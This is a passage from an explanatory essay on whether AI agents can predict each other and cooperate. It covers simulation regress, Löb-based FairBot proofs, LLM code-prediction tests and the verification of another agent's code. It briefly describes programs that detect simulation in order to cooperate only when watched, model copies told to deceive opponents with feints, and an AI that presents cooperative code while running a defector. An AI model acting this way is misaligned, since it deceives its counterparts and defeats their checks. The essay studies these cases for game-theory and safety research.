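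After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that causal decision theory is correct. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal, and two moved the other way. Kimi answered that cooperating with a twin is irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 afterwards. But it never answered that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, before or after training. Its answers seemed to depend partly on whose writing was associated with the question.

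The researchers chose an artificial setting to make the effect easy to produce, and they thought developers might be able to train it away. But the result counts against the idea that a capable reasoner will settle on one decision theory regardless of what its training rewards.

An AI that knows another AI learned from the same text by similar methods still has some grounds for expecting the two of them to reason alike, even if neither has found the truth about decision theory. Kundu and colleagues compared five models on four sets of questions, including Newcomb-like problems, and found similarity scores between 62% and 99%, except on answers to a very difficult academic exam. But a short period of extra training reversed Kimi's view of cooperating with a twin, even though the model had almost everything in common before and after the experiment, including the text it learned from.

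## Can an agent predict another as capable as itself?

Two AIs that learned from the same text by the same methods still have to work out what the other will choose. The obvious way to predict a program is to run a copy of it. This works against a simple opponent, but two AIs that try it on each other may never finish.

### The regress and a way out

Suppose Alice's AI and Bob's AI have each other's code, which makes their task easier than in Dai's scenario. Alice's AI runs a copy of Bob's AI to see whether it will cooperate. But Bob's AI decides by running a copy of Alice's AI, so each simulation starts another. No copy ever reaches a decision, so neither AI does. A faster computer wouldn't help, because it would only start more simulations in the same time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares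 this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by thinking about what the opponent thinks he thinks.

The AIs could stop simulating each other after a fixed number of levels and assume cooperation at the deepest one. But a program that can read the level count can detect when it is being simulated, so it can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

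Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used chance instead. His program cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and does whatever the simulated opponent does. Suppose both AIs run this program with *ε* = 0.1, and each copy draws a random number between 0 and 1 to decide whether to simulate. A run might go like this:

| Program | Number drawn | What it does |
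|---|---|---|
| Alice's AI | 0.62 | Simulates Bob's AI |
| Simulated copy of Bob's AI | 0.35 | Simulates Alice's AI |
| Copy of Alice's AI inside that simulation | 0.04 | Cooperates outright |

The copy of Bob's AI sees cooperation and cooperates, so Alice's actual AI does too. Bob's AI does a separate run, which may be longer or shorter but also ends in cooperation. Each AI needs nine nested simulations on average, and 50 or more only about 0.5% of the time. With *ε* = 0.01, the average would be 99. The forum essay *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long run times as one of the program's weaknesses.

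Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program always cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, and it cooperates with probability *ε* if the opponent always defects. An opponent that switches from always defecting to always cooperating therefore raises the program's chance of cooperating by 1 − *ε*. Under the payoffs used here, the opponent gains from that switch whenever *ε* is below two thirds. When *ε* is 0.1, the program loses 0.1 on average against an opponent that always defects, and the opponent gets 0.3 instead of the 2 it would have gotten by always cooperating.

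The method breaks down with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that a program with two opponents must simulate both, and each of those simulations may start two more. With *ε* = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 others on average, and the process has an eight-in-nine chance of never ending.

One solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below *ε*. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating the others. Otherwise it simulates them with numbers removed from the start of the list, so their counts are smaller. The simulations therefore can't nest more deeply than the original count.

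Even two strangers with hidden code have a similar problem. Yudkowsky suggested that each superintelligence could simulate a range of minds the others might have. If each simulated mind considers 20 candidates of its own, two further levels require 400 simulations.

An AI could avoid this by picking one candidate at random, in proportion to its probability, and copying what that candidate does. But suppose 60% of strangers run this same program and the rest defect. With *ε* = 0.1, the program's chance *c* of cooperating satisfies *c* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × *c*, which gives only 22%, because each level of simulation adds another chance of reaching a defector. Cooperation would have been worthwhile, since 60% is well above one third.

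Simulation has one advantage over searching for a proof of what another program will do, which is that an agent with an exact copy of the program can run it without understanding it. The LessWrong contributor Marcellino doubted that superintelligences could reason about each other's code if that code is a neural network, because the computation might be too difficult. Another participant answered that superintelligences may no longer be neural networks. If they are, one could still run an exact copy of another.

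### What no predictor can do

No amount of intelligence can produce a perfect predictor of all programs. Suppose a program could read any other program's code and always correctly predict whether it would cooperate. Anyone could then write a program that runs this predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no such predictor can exist.

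Rice's theorem extends this to questions about what programs compute. Unless such a question has the same answer for all programs, no general method answers it correctly in every case.

Cooper and colleagues faced this limit when designing their programs. They wanted to know whether an opponent's choice depends on its private random numbers, but no method can determine this in every case. Their programs instead check whether the opponent reads those numbers at all. This check catches every program whose choice depends on the numbers, though it may also flag a program that reads them and ignores them.

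Rice's theorem also puts no limit on how long the programs can run. If a program is certain to stop within an hour, a predictor can run it for an hour and see what it does. But the predictor needs at least as much computing time as its target, and two equally powerful agents cannot each have more computing time than the other.

Foster and Young found a different obstacle in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). They considered matching pennies, a game in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. Alice wins a prize if the coins match, and Bob wins it if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each can predict that the other will do so.

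Foster and Young then replaced the dollar with prizes such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips, whose value only the recipient knows. Suppose Alice and Bob have played once a day for ten days, and Bob has alternated between tails and heads. Alice expects tails next, so she chooses tails. But if Bob also predicts well, he foresees this and chooses heads, which makes Alice's prediction wrong.

The two players can both predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. A rational player does this only if she expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails. If payoffs can take any value within a range, the probability of an exact tie is zero.

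The theorem concerns two perfectly rational players who repeat a game and learn only from each other's actions. One player's gain must be almost exactly the other's loss, and in every equilibrium both players must randomise over all their available actions. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other. This holds whatever the players initially believe, however they learn and however far ahead they look.

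A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma meets neither condition on the game, and it offers no past actions to learn from. Foster and Young have a corollary that prediction fails with some positive probability in every finite game, but it assumes errors in the payoffs that can be large enough to turn any game into something like matching pennies.

Wolpert (2007) defined an inference device as anything that someone can set up in various ways and that then gives a yes-or-no answer. One device can infer another if some setup guarantees that it correctly answers "Will the other answer yes?", and some setup guarantees the same for "Will the other answer no?" His paper, *Physical limits of inference*, proved that two devices cannot both infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. This limit does not depend on learning, computing power or the laws of physics.

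To prove this, suppose Alice's and Bob's devices could each predict the other's answer correctly. If Alice's device is set up to answer whether Bob's will answer yes, the two answers must match. If Bob's is set up to answer whether Alice's will answer no, the two answers must differ. Both setups are possible at once, so the answers would have to both match and differ, which is a contradiction.

Wolpert's definition of inference requires more than cooperation does. Twin devices that always give the same answer cannot infer each other, because neither can be set up to answer "yes" exactly when the other answers "no." Yet if "yes" means cooperating, a functional decision theorist who knows that the devices are twins knows all she needs to. Wolpert notes that these limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want answers to a particular set of questions, not every possible one.

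### Agents with correct beliefs about their equals

Other researchers have studied whether agents can at least hold sensible beliefs about others that are reasoning about them. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players of a repeated game will learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth," meaning that they give some probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. This condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others' strategies. A useful set of strategies therefore has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

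Wyeth and colleagues retell an example from Kalai and Lehrer. Two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each believes the other will cooperate until an unknown round arrives or someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who thinks the other will probably defect in round 50 may want to defect in round 49. That is another strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But the example covers only one known game and a very narrow range of opponents.

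In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a much larger set. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs, including those that query the same oracle. A typical query is whether a program's chance of cooperating is above 50%. If the chance is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random.

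This freedom lets the oracle handle the contrarian program. Suppose the program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to cooperate than defect, then defects if the answer is "yes" and cooperates if the answer is "no". The oracle answers "yes" half the time, so the program cooperates half the time and there is no contradiction. With such an oracle, an agent's beliefs can contain a grain of truth even about other agents as powerful as itself.

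Wyeth and colleagues filled a gap in the 2016 work by proving the result for known repeated games, the setting Kalai and Lehrer had studied. In these games, players with beliefs of this kind eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. A related result holds even when players don't know the game or that other players exist, if they keep exploring by sometimes acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from their beliefs.

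Foster and Young's theorem does not contradict this, because it requires payoffs that can vary by arbitrary amounts, which Wyeth and colleagues' setting excludes. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that heads and tails have exactly equal value, which makes randomising rational.

These results do not yet cover Dai's two AIs. An ordinary computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close the approximation is. All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in the real world, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Two AIs from different planets would have no such shared starting point. Convergence also takes many rounds, but Dai's AIs play only once.

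Correct beliefs would not necessarily lead to cooperation either, because each agent in this research treats the others' strategies as fixed when choosing its own, as a causal decision theorist does.

### Predicting agents that want others to predict them

The contrarian program and the players in matching pennies are hard to predict because they do the opposite of what others expect. A conditional cooperator, by contrast, gains when another conditional cooperator predicts it correctly, so its designer has a reason to make it easy to predict. The impossibility theorems rule out a method that can predict every program, but two cooperative agents only need to predict each other.

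Predicting an action can even help bring it about. Suppose two agents each cooperate with the same probability that they expect the other to cooperate. Both will then cooperate if they expect cooperation and defect if they expect defection. Either pair of expectations would be correct, so accurate prediction does not determine which pair the agents will have.

A forum participant described a version of Oesterheld's program that queries a reflective oracle about the opponent instead of running it. The program still cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*, so each agent's chance of cooperating is *ε* plus (1 − *ε*) times the other's chance. Because *ε* is greater than zero, the only solution is for both to cooperate with certainty.

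An agent can also defect whenever it fails to predict its opponent, as Gauthier's constrained maximisers do. If 60% of strangers are conditional cooperators, and two of them predict each other in three quarters of their meetings, this policy gives them an average payoff of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for cooperating with everyone. But this calculation assumes that when two conditional cooperators meet, either both predict each other or neither does.

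### Simulating the universe

All the simulation methods that work on a particular opponent need its exact code. Dai suggested that a powerful AI might get this code by deducing the laws of physics and simulating history up to the other AI's creation. Designers can fake records, but that would not change the history being simulated. Dai also thought an AI might run such a simulation because of how it makes decisions, without setting out to learn the code.

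Many places in the simulated universe may fit the AI's observations, and quantum randomness adds many possible histories. The participant who raised this problem therefore thought that a simulation gives the AI no new evidence and only lets it make the best possible prediction from what it already knows. Dai agreed that the suggestion assumes a universe where superintelligent AIs naturally have enough evidence to infer each other's code, and thought this quite plausible but by no means certain.

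A simulation could still be very useful, because it would give the AI a reliable estimate of what share of the strangers it might have met are conditional cooperators. Dai and Yudkowsky could only guess at that share.

The simulating AI is part of the universe it simulates. The French scholar Laplace claimed that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error. Wolpert argues that this is wrong, in a limited sense, even in a universe without quantum randomness. For every inference device, he constructs a question it cannot be sure to answer correctly, which is, in effect, whether the device will answer "no." The device fails even if someone programs the correct answer into it beforehand.

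This does not rule out Dai's suggestion, because the other AI's code was fixed in the past and need not depend on what the simulating AI concludes. A simulation that contains the computer running it also need not be contradictory. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that, under an assumption about how computation relates to physics, we might be living in a simulation that we ourselves are running.

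But learning the other AI's code is not enough to predict what it will do. If both AIs learn each other's code, they face the regress again and need something like Oesterheld's program to escape it. If only one does, the other cannot base its choice on the first one's code, so the first has a reason to cooperate only if the two already reason in similar ways.

### How well language models predict

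Language models can predict what simple programs will do fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested models on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all from a public code library. A model read a strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to find the correct answer.

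They removed explanatory comments from the code and tested versions with the class names hidden, because a name can reveal what a strategy does. In the hardest version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original names | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
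| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made only a small difference, so the best models were probably following the logic of the code. Reasoning step by step helped every model tested with and without it, perhaps because it let the models trace a program's moves one at a time. The models were less accurate on strategies that use random numbers. Current models are more capable and would probably do better.

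Accuracy at this level could be enough for cooperation. Suppose each agent reads the other's code, cooperates if it judges the other to be a cooperator, and judges cooperators and defectors correctly with the same probability *a*. A designer who submits a cooperator instead of a defector raises the other agent's chance of cooperating from 1 − *a* to *a*. Under the payoffs used here, submitting a cooperator is worthwhile if that increase, 2*a* − 1, is more than a third, so *a* must be above two thirds.

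But the strategies in the test were much simpler than the models reading them, and they faced an opponent whose behaviour never changed. None of the strategies tried to predict the model in return, so the test did not involve the regress.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner came closer to mutual prediction by having copies of one model, Kimi K2, play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy read its opponent's program from the previous stage, then wrote its own program to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It therefore had to anticipate both how its opponent's program would change and how the opponent would read its own. Some copies were told to deceive their opponents where this would help. They tried to exploit others more often, and only they used feints, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The same was true in a more complex game in which players collect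 coins on a grid.

This suggests that a model may struggle to outwit an equally capable opponent that can see its past code. It is weaker evidence about prediction itself, because the copies could also respond to a betrayal after seeing it, whereas an AI in Dai's game would have only one chance to predict its opponent.

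## What agents can achieve once they can read each other's code

An AI with only one chance to predict its opponent could still be certain of the result if it could prove what the opponent will do. Suppose that, before they play, Alice's and Bob's AIs each receive the exact code that the other will run.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest way for a program to use its opponent's code is to compare it with its own. A copy-matching program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. It can produce its own text using a standard technique for writing programs that print themselves. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits the idea to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

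If both designers submit this program, both AIs cooperate and each gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's AI defects, so Bob gets at most 0. Neither designer gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, a concept that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

Dai's argument for adding an exception fails here, as it did when the AIs could see how similar they were. If Alice adds a line of code that makes her AI defect, that line makes Bob's AI defect too, so she loses 2.

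But copy-matching is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. They also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Designers who have never agreed on a text will almost never write programs that match. A designer can add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but has to think of each one in advance.

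### Cooperating after finding a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Statements in Peano Arithmetic can express facts about programs and proofs because both can be coded as numbers.

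Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. This is surprising because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so they seem bound to stall. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% wrongly guessed that both programs would defect.

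The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ *X* for "the system proves *X*", and □*X* for the statement, inside the system, that a proof of *X* exists. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □*X* → *X*, then ⊢ *X*.

By Löb's theorem, if the system proves that *X* is true if provable (□*X* → *X*), then it also proves *X*. It can therefore prove □*X* → *X* only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every statement. For example, a system that proved "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1.

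Let *A* mean that Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and *B* that Bob's cooperates with Alice's. The argument then takes five lines.

| Line | What the system proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □*B* → *A*, and □*A* → *B* | Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
| 2 | (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*) | Combine the two halves of line 1 |
| 3 | □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*) | A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each |
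| 4 | □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*) | Combine lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | *A* and *B* | Apply Löb's theorem to line 4 |

Since the system proves that both cooperate, each FairBot's search succeeds, and both do cooperate.

Löb's theorem avoids the apparent regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. In this case, the sentence is "If this sentence has a proof, both FairBots cooperate." Call it *S*. The system can reason as follows:

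1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *S* has one. Putting this together with what *S* says, it can prove that both FairBots cooperate.
2. By line 4 of the table, if there is a proof that both cooperate, they do.
3. So if *S* has a proof, both cooperate. This is exactly what *S* says, so the system has now proved *S*.
4. Since *S* has a proof, both cooperate.

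FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will too, so it can't be exploited as long as its formal system proves only truths. A designer whose program faces FairBot therefore never gets 3 and can do no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, because FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does and not on how the opponent's code is written. They can also use different formal systems, as long as each proves everything that some suitable common system proves. Barasz and colleagues note that the two systems can even contradict each other. Two FairBots would still cooperate if one assumed that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other assumed that it isn't.

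Alice and Bob can cooperate without choosing the same method. Oesterheld considered FairBot against his own program, which simulates its opponent and usually copies what it sees. If there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and if FairBot cooperates, so does the simulator. Löb's theorem then implies that both cooperate. Copy-matching programs, which cooperate only with copies of themselves, don't cooperate with either of them. Being able to use different methods is a great advantage for strangers, who had no chance to agree on one before meeting.

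### Limiting the length of proofs

FairBot's search never ends if there is no proof to find, so Critch limited the search to proofs of at most *k* characters. The resulting program is the DupocBot used in the transparency experiments. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, two DupocBots both defect.

To show that two DupocBots cooperate when their proof-length limit *k* is large, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate. The proof system can prove, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true, because the DupocBots would find that proof and cooperate. Critch's theorem then implies that *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold. The journal version of Critch's paper appeared in 2019.

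Critch also showed that the two programs can differ, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will and allows somewhat longer proofs when the other's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits on proof length are high enough.

These results required assumptions about how efficiently a formal system can verify its own proofs. Critch and colleagues assumed that the work needed to verify a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved that, in their system, it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is much weaker, but it is enough for two DupocBots to cooperate.

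It is still unclear how large *k* has to be. The proof by Duclaux and colleagues shows that a threshold exists without calculating it, and *Math for AI safety* lists the calculation as an open problem. Searching is also slow if the program tries every possible text in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, each extra character multiplies the work by 100. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, and Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

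### Payor's lemma and confidence in place of proof

Critch and colleagues found the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof unsatisfying, because its meaning is hard to relate to the agents. They hoped for a more direct argument. James Payor later found a related result that gets by without such a sentence, and Critch used it as another route to cooperation. Payor's lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□*X* → *X*) → *X*, then ⊢ *X*.

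To use it, the designers have to change the test their programs apply. Let *X* mean that both programs cooperate. Each program now cooperates if it finds a proof of □*X* → *X*, which says that if mutual cooperation is provable, it will happen. If such a proof exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so the lemma's condition holds. The rest is short:

1. ⊢ *X* → (□*X* → *X*), because if *X* is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
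2. ⊢ □*X* → □(□*X* → *X*), because line 1 turns any proof of *X* into a proof of □*X* → *X*.
3. ⊢ □*X* → *X*, by line 2 and the lemma's condition.
4. ⊢ □(□*X* → *X*), because line 3 has a proof and the system can check it.
5. ⊢ *X*, by line 4 and the lemma's condition.

These programs can't be exploited either, and the proof again uses Löb's theorem. If one of them finds a proof of □*X* → *X*, then by Löb's theorem *X* is provable, so the opponent cooperates.

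Payor's argument also works for agents that act on confidence. Suppose □*X* now means "both agents are at least 90% confident of *X*", and each agent cooperates if it is at least 90% confident of □*X* → *X*. The five lines still hold if the agents are certain of whatever the system proves, and are at least as confident of a statement as of any other that provably implies it. The usual proof of Löb's theorem doesn't carry over so easily, because it combines separate statements, and confidence can fall at each step. An agent that is 90% confident of *X*, and 90% confident that *X* implies *Y*, may be only 80% confident of *Y*.

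The system still has to prove that both agents' confidence behaves in this way. The agents also lose the guarantee against exploitation, because a confident agent can be wrong.

Critch and colleagues describe another program that tolerates uncertainty. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and cooperates with probability *q* if it finds one. For large *k*, two such programs with *q* = 0.9 both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent. Under the payoffs used here, each gets 1.8 on average.

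An agent may also have to act before it has found a proof. *Math for AI safety* suggests logical induction, a method that assigns market prices to unproved statements and revises them as more proofs are found. The prices must not let a trader with limited computing power make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent could use this method to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate, but the method alone doesn't establish when two such agents would cooperate.

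### Cooperating with programs that would cooperate anyway

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. A conditional cooperator would defect against CooperateBot.

Barasz and colleagues designed a stricter program, PrudentBot, to avoid this waste. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and it can't be exploited.

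The second test needs a stronger formal system than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. But Peano Arithmetic can't prove that there is no such proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that a statement has no proof would also prove the system consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it ran both tests in the weaker system, it couldn't cooperate with copies of itself.

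### Proving that a search will fail

A similar problem is harder to avoid when proofs have limited length. A program may cooperate only because it searched for a proof of something else and found none. To predict this, its opponent has to prove that the search fails, and that proof may be longer than the opponent's limit.

Duclaux and colleagues show that some failed proof searches have no proof of their failure within the same length limit. Consider a program that searches for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that it will defect against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. Suppose every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit. That would yield a short proof that this program defects, which is what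 it was looking for, so the search would have succeeded.

Logicians have not settled how much longer such proofs must be. The answer depends on how many characters a system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to *n* characters ends in a contradiction. The system can prove this for any given *n*, but nobody knows whether a proof of roughly *n* characters is enough.

PrudentBot's behavior depends on whether there are short proofs that its opponent's search fails, because its second test often requires one. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with limited proof length. It cooperates with copies of itself and with DupocBot if the short proofs exist, and defects against both if they don't. The stricter PrudentBot saves 1 when it meets CooperateBot, but it may lose 2 whenever it meets another PrudentBot.

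### Outcomes that defy intuition

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues proved that two CupodBots with high enough limits defect against each other, even though CupodBot never exploits its opponents and seems friendlier than DupocBot. The argument is the same as for two DupocBots, with defection in place of cooperation. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and both find it.

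With a very small limit, they would find no proof and cooperate, so knowing more makes them worse off. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. If each is ready to defect once it can confidently predict that the other will, opening their records to each other might be enough to make both defect.

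They also studied a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that, if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Two of these programs cooperate with each other, although a stand-off might seem likely because each is willing to cooperate only if the other will. The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, because "if I cooperate, you will" is true of an opponent that cooperates anyway, even though that opponent's choice doesn't depend on the program's.

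Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests they should take opposite actions, but the symmetry might fail because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them in the formal system that checks the proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues solved this in 2026 by constructing a formal system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping the actions throughout a valid proof in this system produces another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 3, and CupodBot gets −1.

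Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in the 2022 work by Critch and colleagues, which described a program that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues stated that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but with a high enough limit on its proof search, it defects against everyone. The statement "If I cooperate, you will defect" is automatically true if the program doesn't cooperate. A proof that the program will defect therefore also proves this statement, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

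Designers who can read both programs may therefore still misjudge what the programs will do. Duclaux and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by writing their results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program against itself. The other nine depend on the open problem about proof length.

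### Which equilibria exist, and which ones populations reach

Duclaux and colleagues then worked out all the equilibria for their library of eight programs, assuming that short proofs of failed searches don't exist. Each designer could choose a program at random, with any probabilities. They found 21 extreme equilibria, which can be mixed to produce all the others. These 21 fall into three groups.

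| Group | Extreme equilibria | Programs the designers use | Chance that both cooperate | Each designer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each designer chooses DupocBot at least one ninth of the time. DupocBot keeps the other designer from gaining by defecting. For example, if Bob chooses CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot the rest, Alice averages 2 whether she submits DefectBot or cooperates. If Bob chose CooperateBot any more often, she would do better to defect.

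Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate, but cooperation isn't guaranteed because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If Bob submits DefectBot, no program can get Alice more than 0, so she has no reason to switch from DefectBot.

Evolutionary simulations gave more encouraging results. All 1,000 populations, simulated in the same way as in the transparency experiments, reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all 1,000, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived alongside it in 955. DupocBot can spread among defectors because it gets 0 against DefectBot, just as DefectBot does, but gets 2 whenever it meets another DupocBot.

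This advantage is small while DupocBot is rare, and some opponents can cancel it. The researchers added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. Against that program, DefectBot scores 3 and DupocBot scores 0. With both programs added, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%. With the original eight programs, but assuming short proofs of failed searches do exist, the share was 95.9%.

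Alice and Bob each choose only once, so evolution can't select their programs. But if Alice is unsure what Bob will submit, she has some reason to avoid DefectBot. In Duclaux and colleagues' results, PrudentBot does at least as well as DefectBot against all fourteen programs they studied, and better against several, however the open problem is resolved. This can't hold for every possible opponent, because someone could write a program that cooperates with every program except PrudentBot.

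### Judgment instead of proof

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces formal proof with a language model's judgment. Each strategy is a short document in plain English. When two strategies meet, each takes a turn as "dictator" and either splits a sum of money with the other or takes it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and works out what the dictator's strategy implies. Over both turns, each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, it gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. These payoffs are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

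In a tournament among nine strategies, a conditional cooperator called Mirror came first with a total of 59.1. Mirror shares with strategies that would share with it. A strategy that always shares came eighth with 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4. Claude judged the 81 decisions in the tournament, and two other language models each agreed with it on at least 96% of them.

As with programs, it is an equilibrium for everyone to submit the strategy that always takes. But a strategy called Cooperation coalition does at least as well as always taking against each of the nine entrants, and better against some. An author who thinks any of the nine might be submitted therefore has no reason to choose the strategy that always takes.

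When Mirror meets itself, the two copies could consistently both share or both take. Löb's theorem settles a similar question for two FairBots, but the logic doesn't settle this one. The copies share only because the language model acting as judge classifies Mirror as a friendly strategy. Two agents that relied on different judges might not get the same answer.

Two strategies that cooperate conditionally can fail to cooperate with each other, even when they can read each other's rules, because they treat a third party differently. Cooperation coalition takes from any strategy that shares with defectors, including the one that always shares, because that sharing helps defectors. Chivalry treats each strategy as that strategy would treat one that always shares. It therefore takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from it in return. Each gets 4.11 instead of 6.87, although both share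 with Mirror and with copies of themselves.

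## How an agent could prove which code it is running

A theorem that two programs cooperate is only useful to agents that run those programs. In models of program equilibrium, the rules guarantee that each player sees the other's true code, but two AIs that meet as strangers have no such guarantee. Bob's AI could send Alice's AI the text of FairBot, with a valid proof that FairBot will cooperate, and then run DefectBot. If Alice's AI relied on the proof and cooperated, it would get −1.

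An agent has to learn what code a machine is running by observation, because it is a fact about the physical world. One LessWrong participant suggested attaching a probe to the other AI's processor, copying its memory, reconstructing the program and then proving theorems about it. He admitted that this is unrealistic for today's AI hardware. But an agent could refuse to cooperate with any AI that won't first move itself onto a single processor in an isolated box.

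He also thought the inspector doesn't need to be smarter than the agent it inspects. He gave the example of airport security, which doesn't have to outwit every smuggler as long as smuggling is harder than travelling without contraband. Another participant replied that airport staff know roughly what to look for and can survive a mistake, whereas an agent inspecting a superintelligence can't list the tricks to look for and may not survive misjudging it.

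### Three things to show

Alice's AI needs to establish three facts about Bob's AI: it is running the agreed code now, it will still be running that code when it chooses, and no other program can choose in its place.

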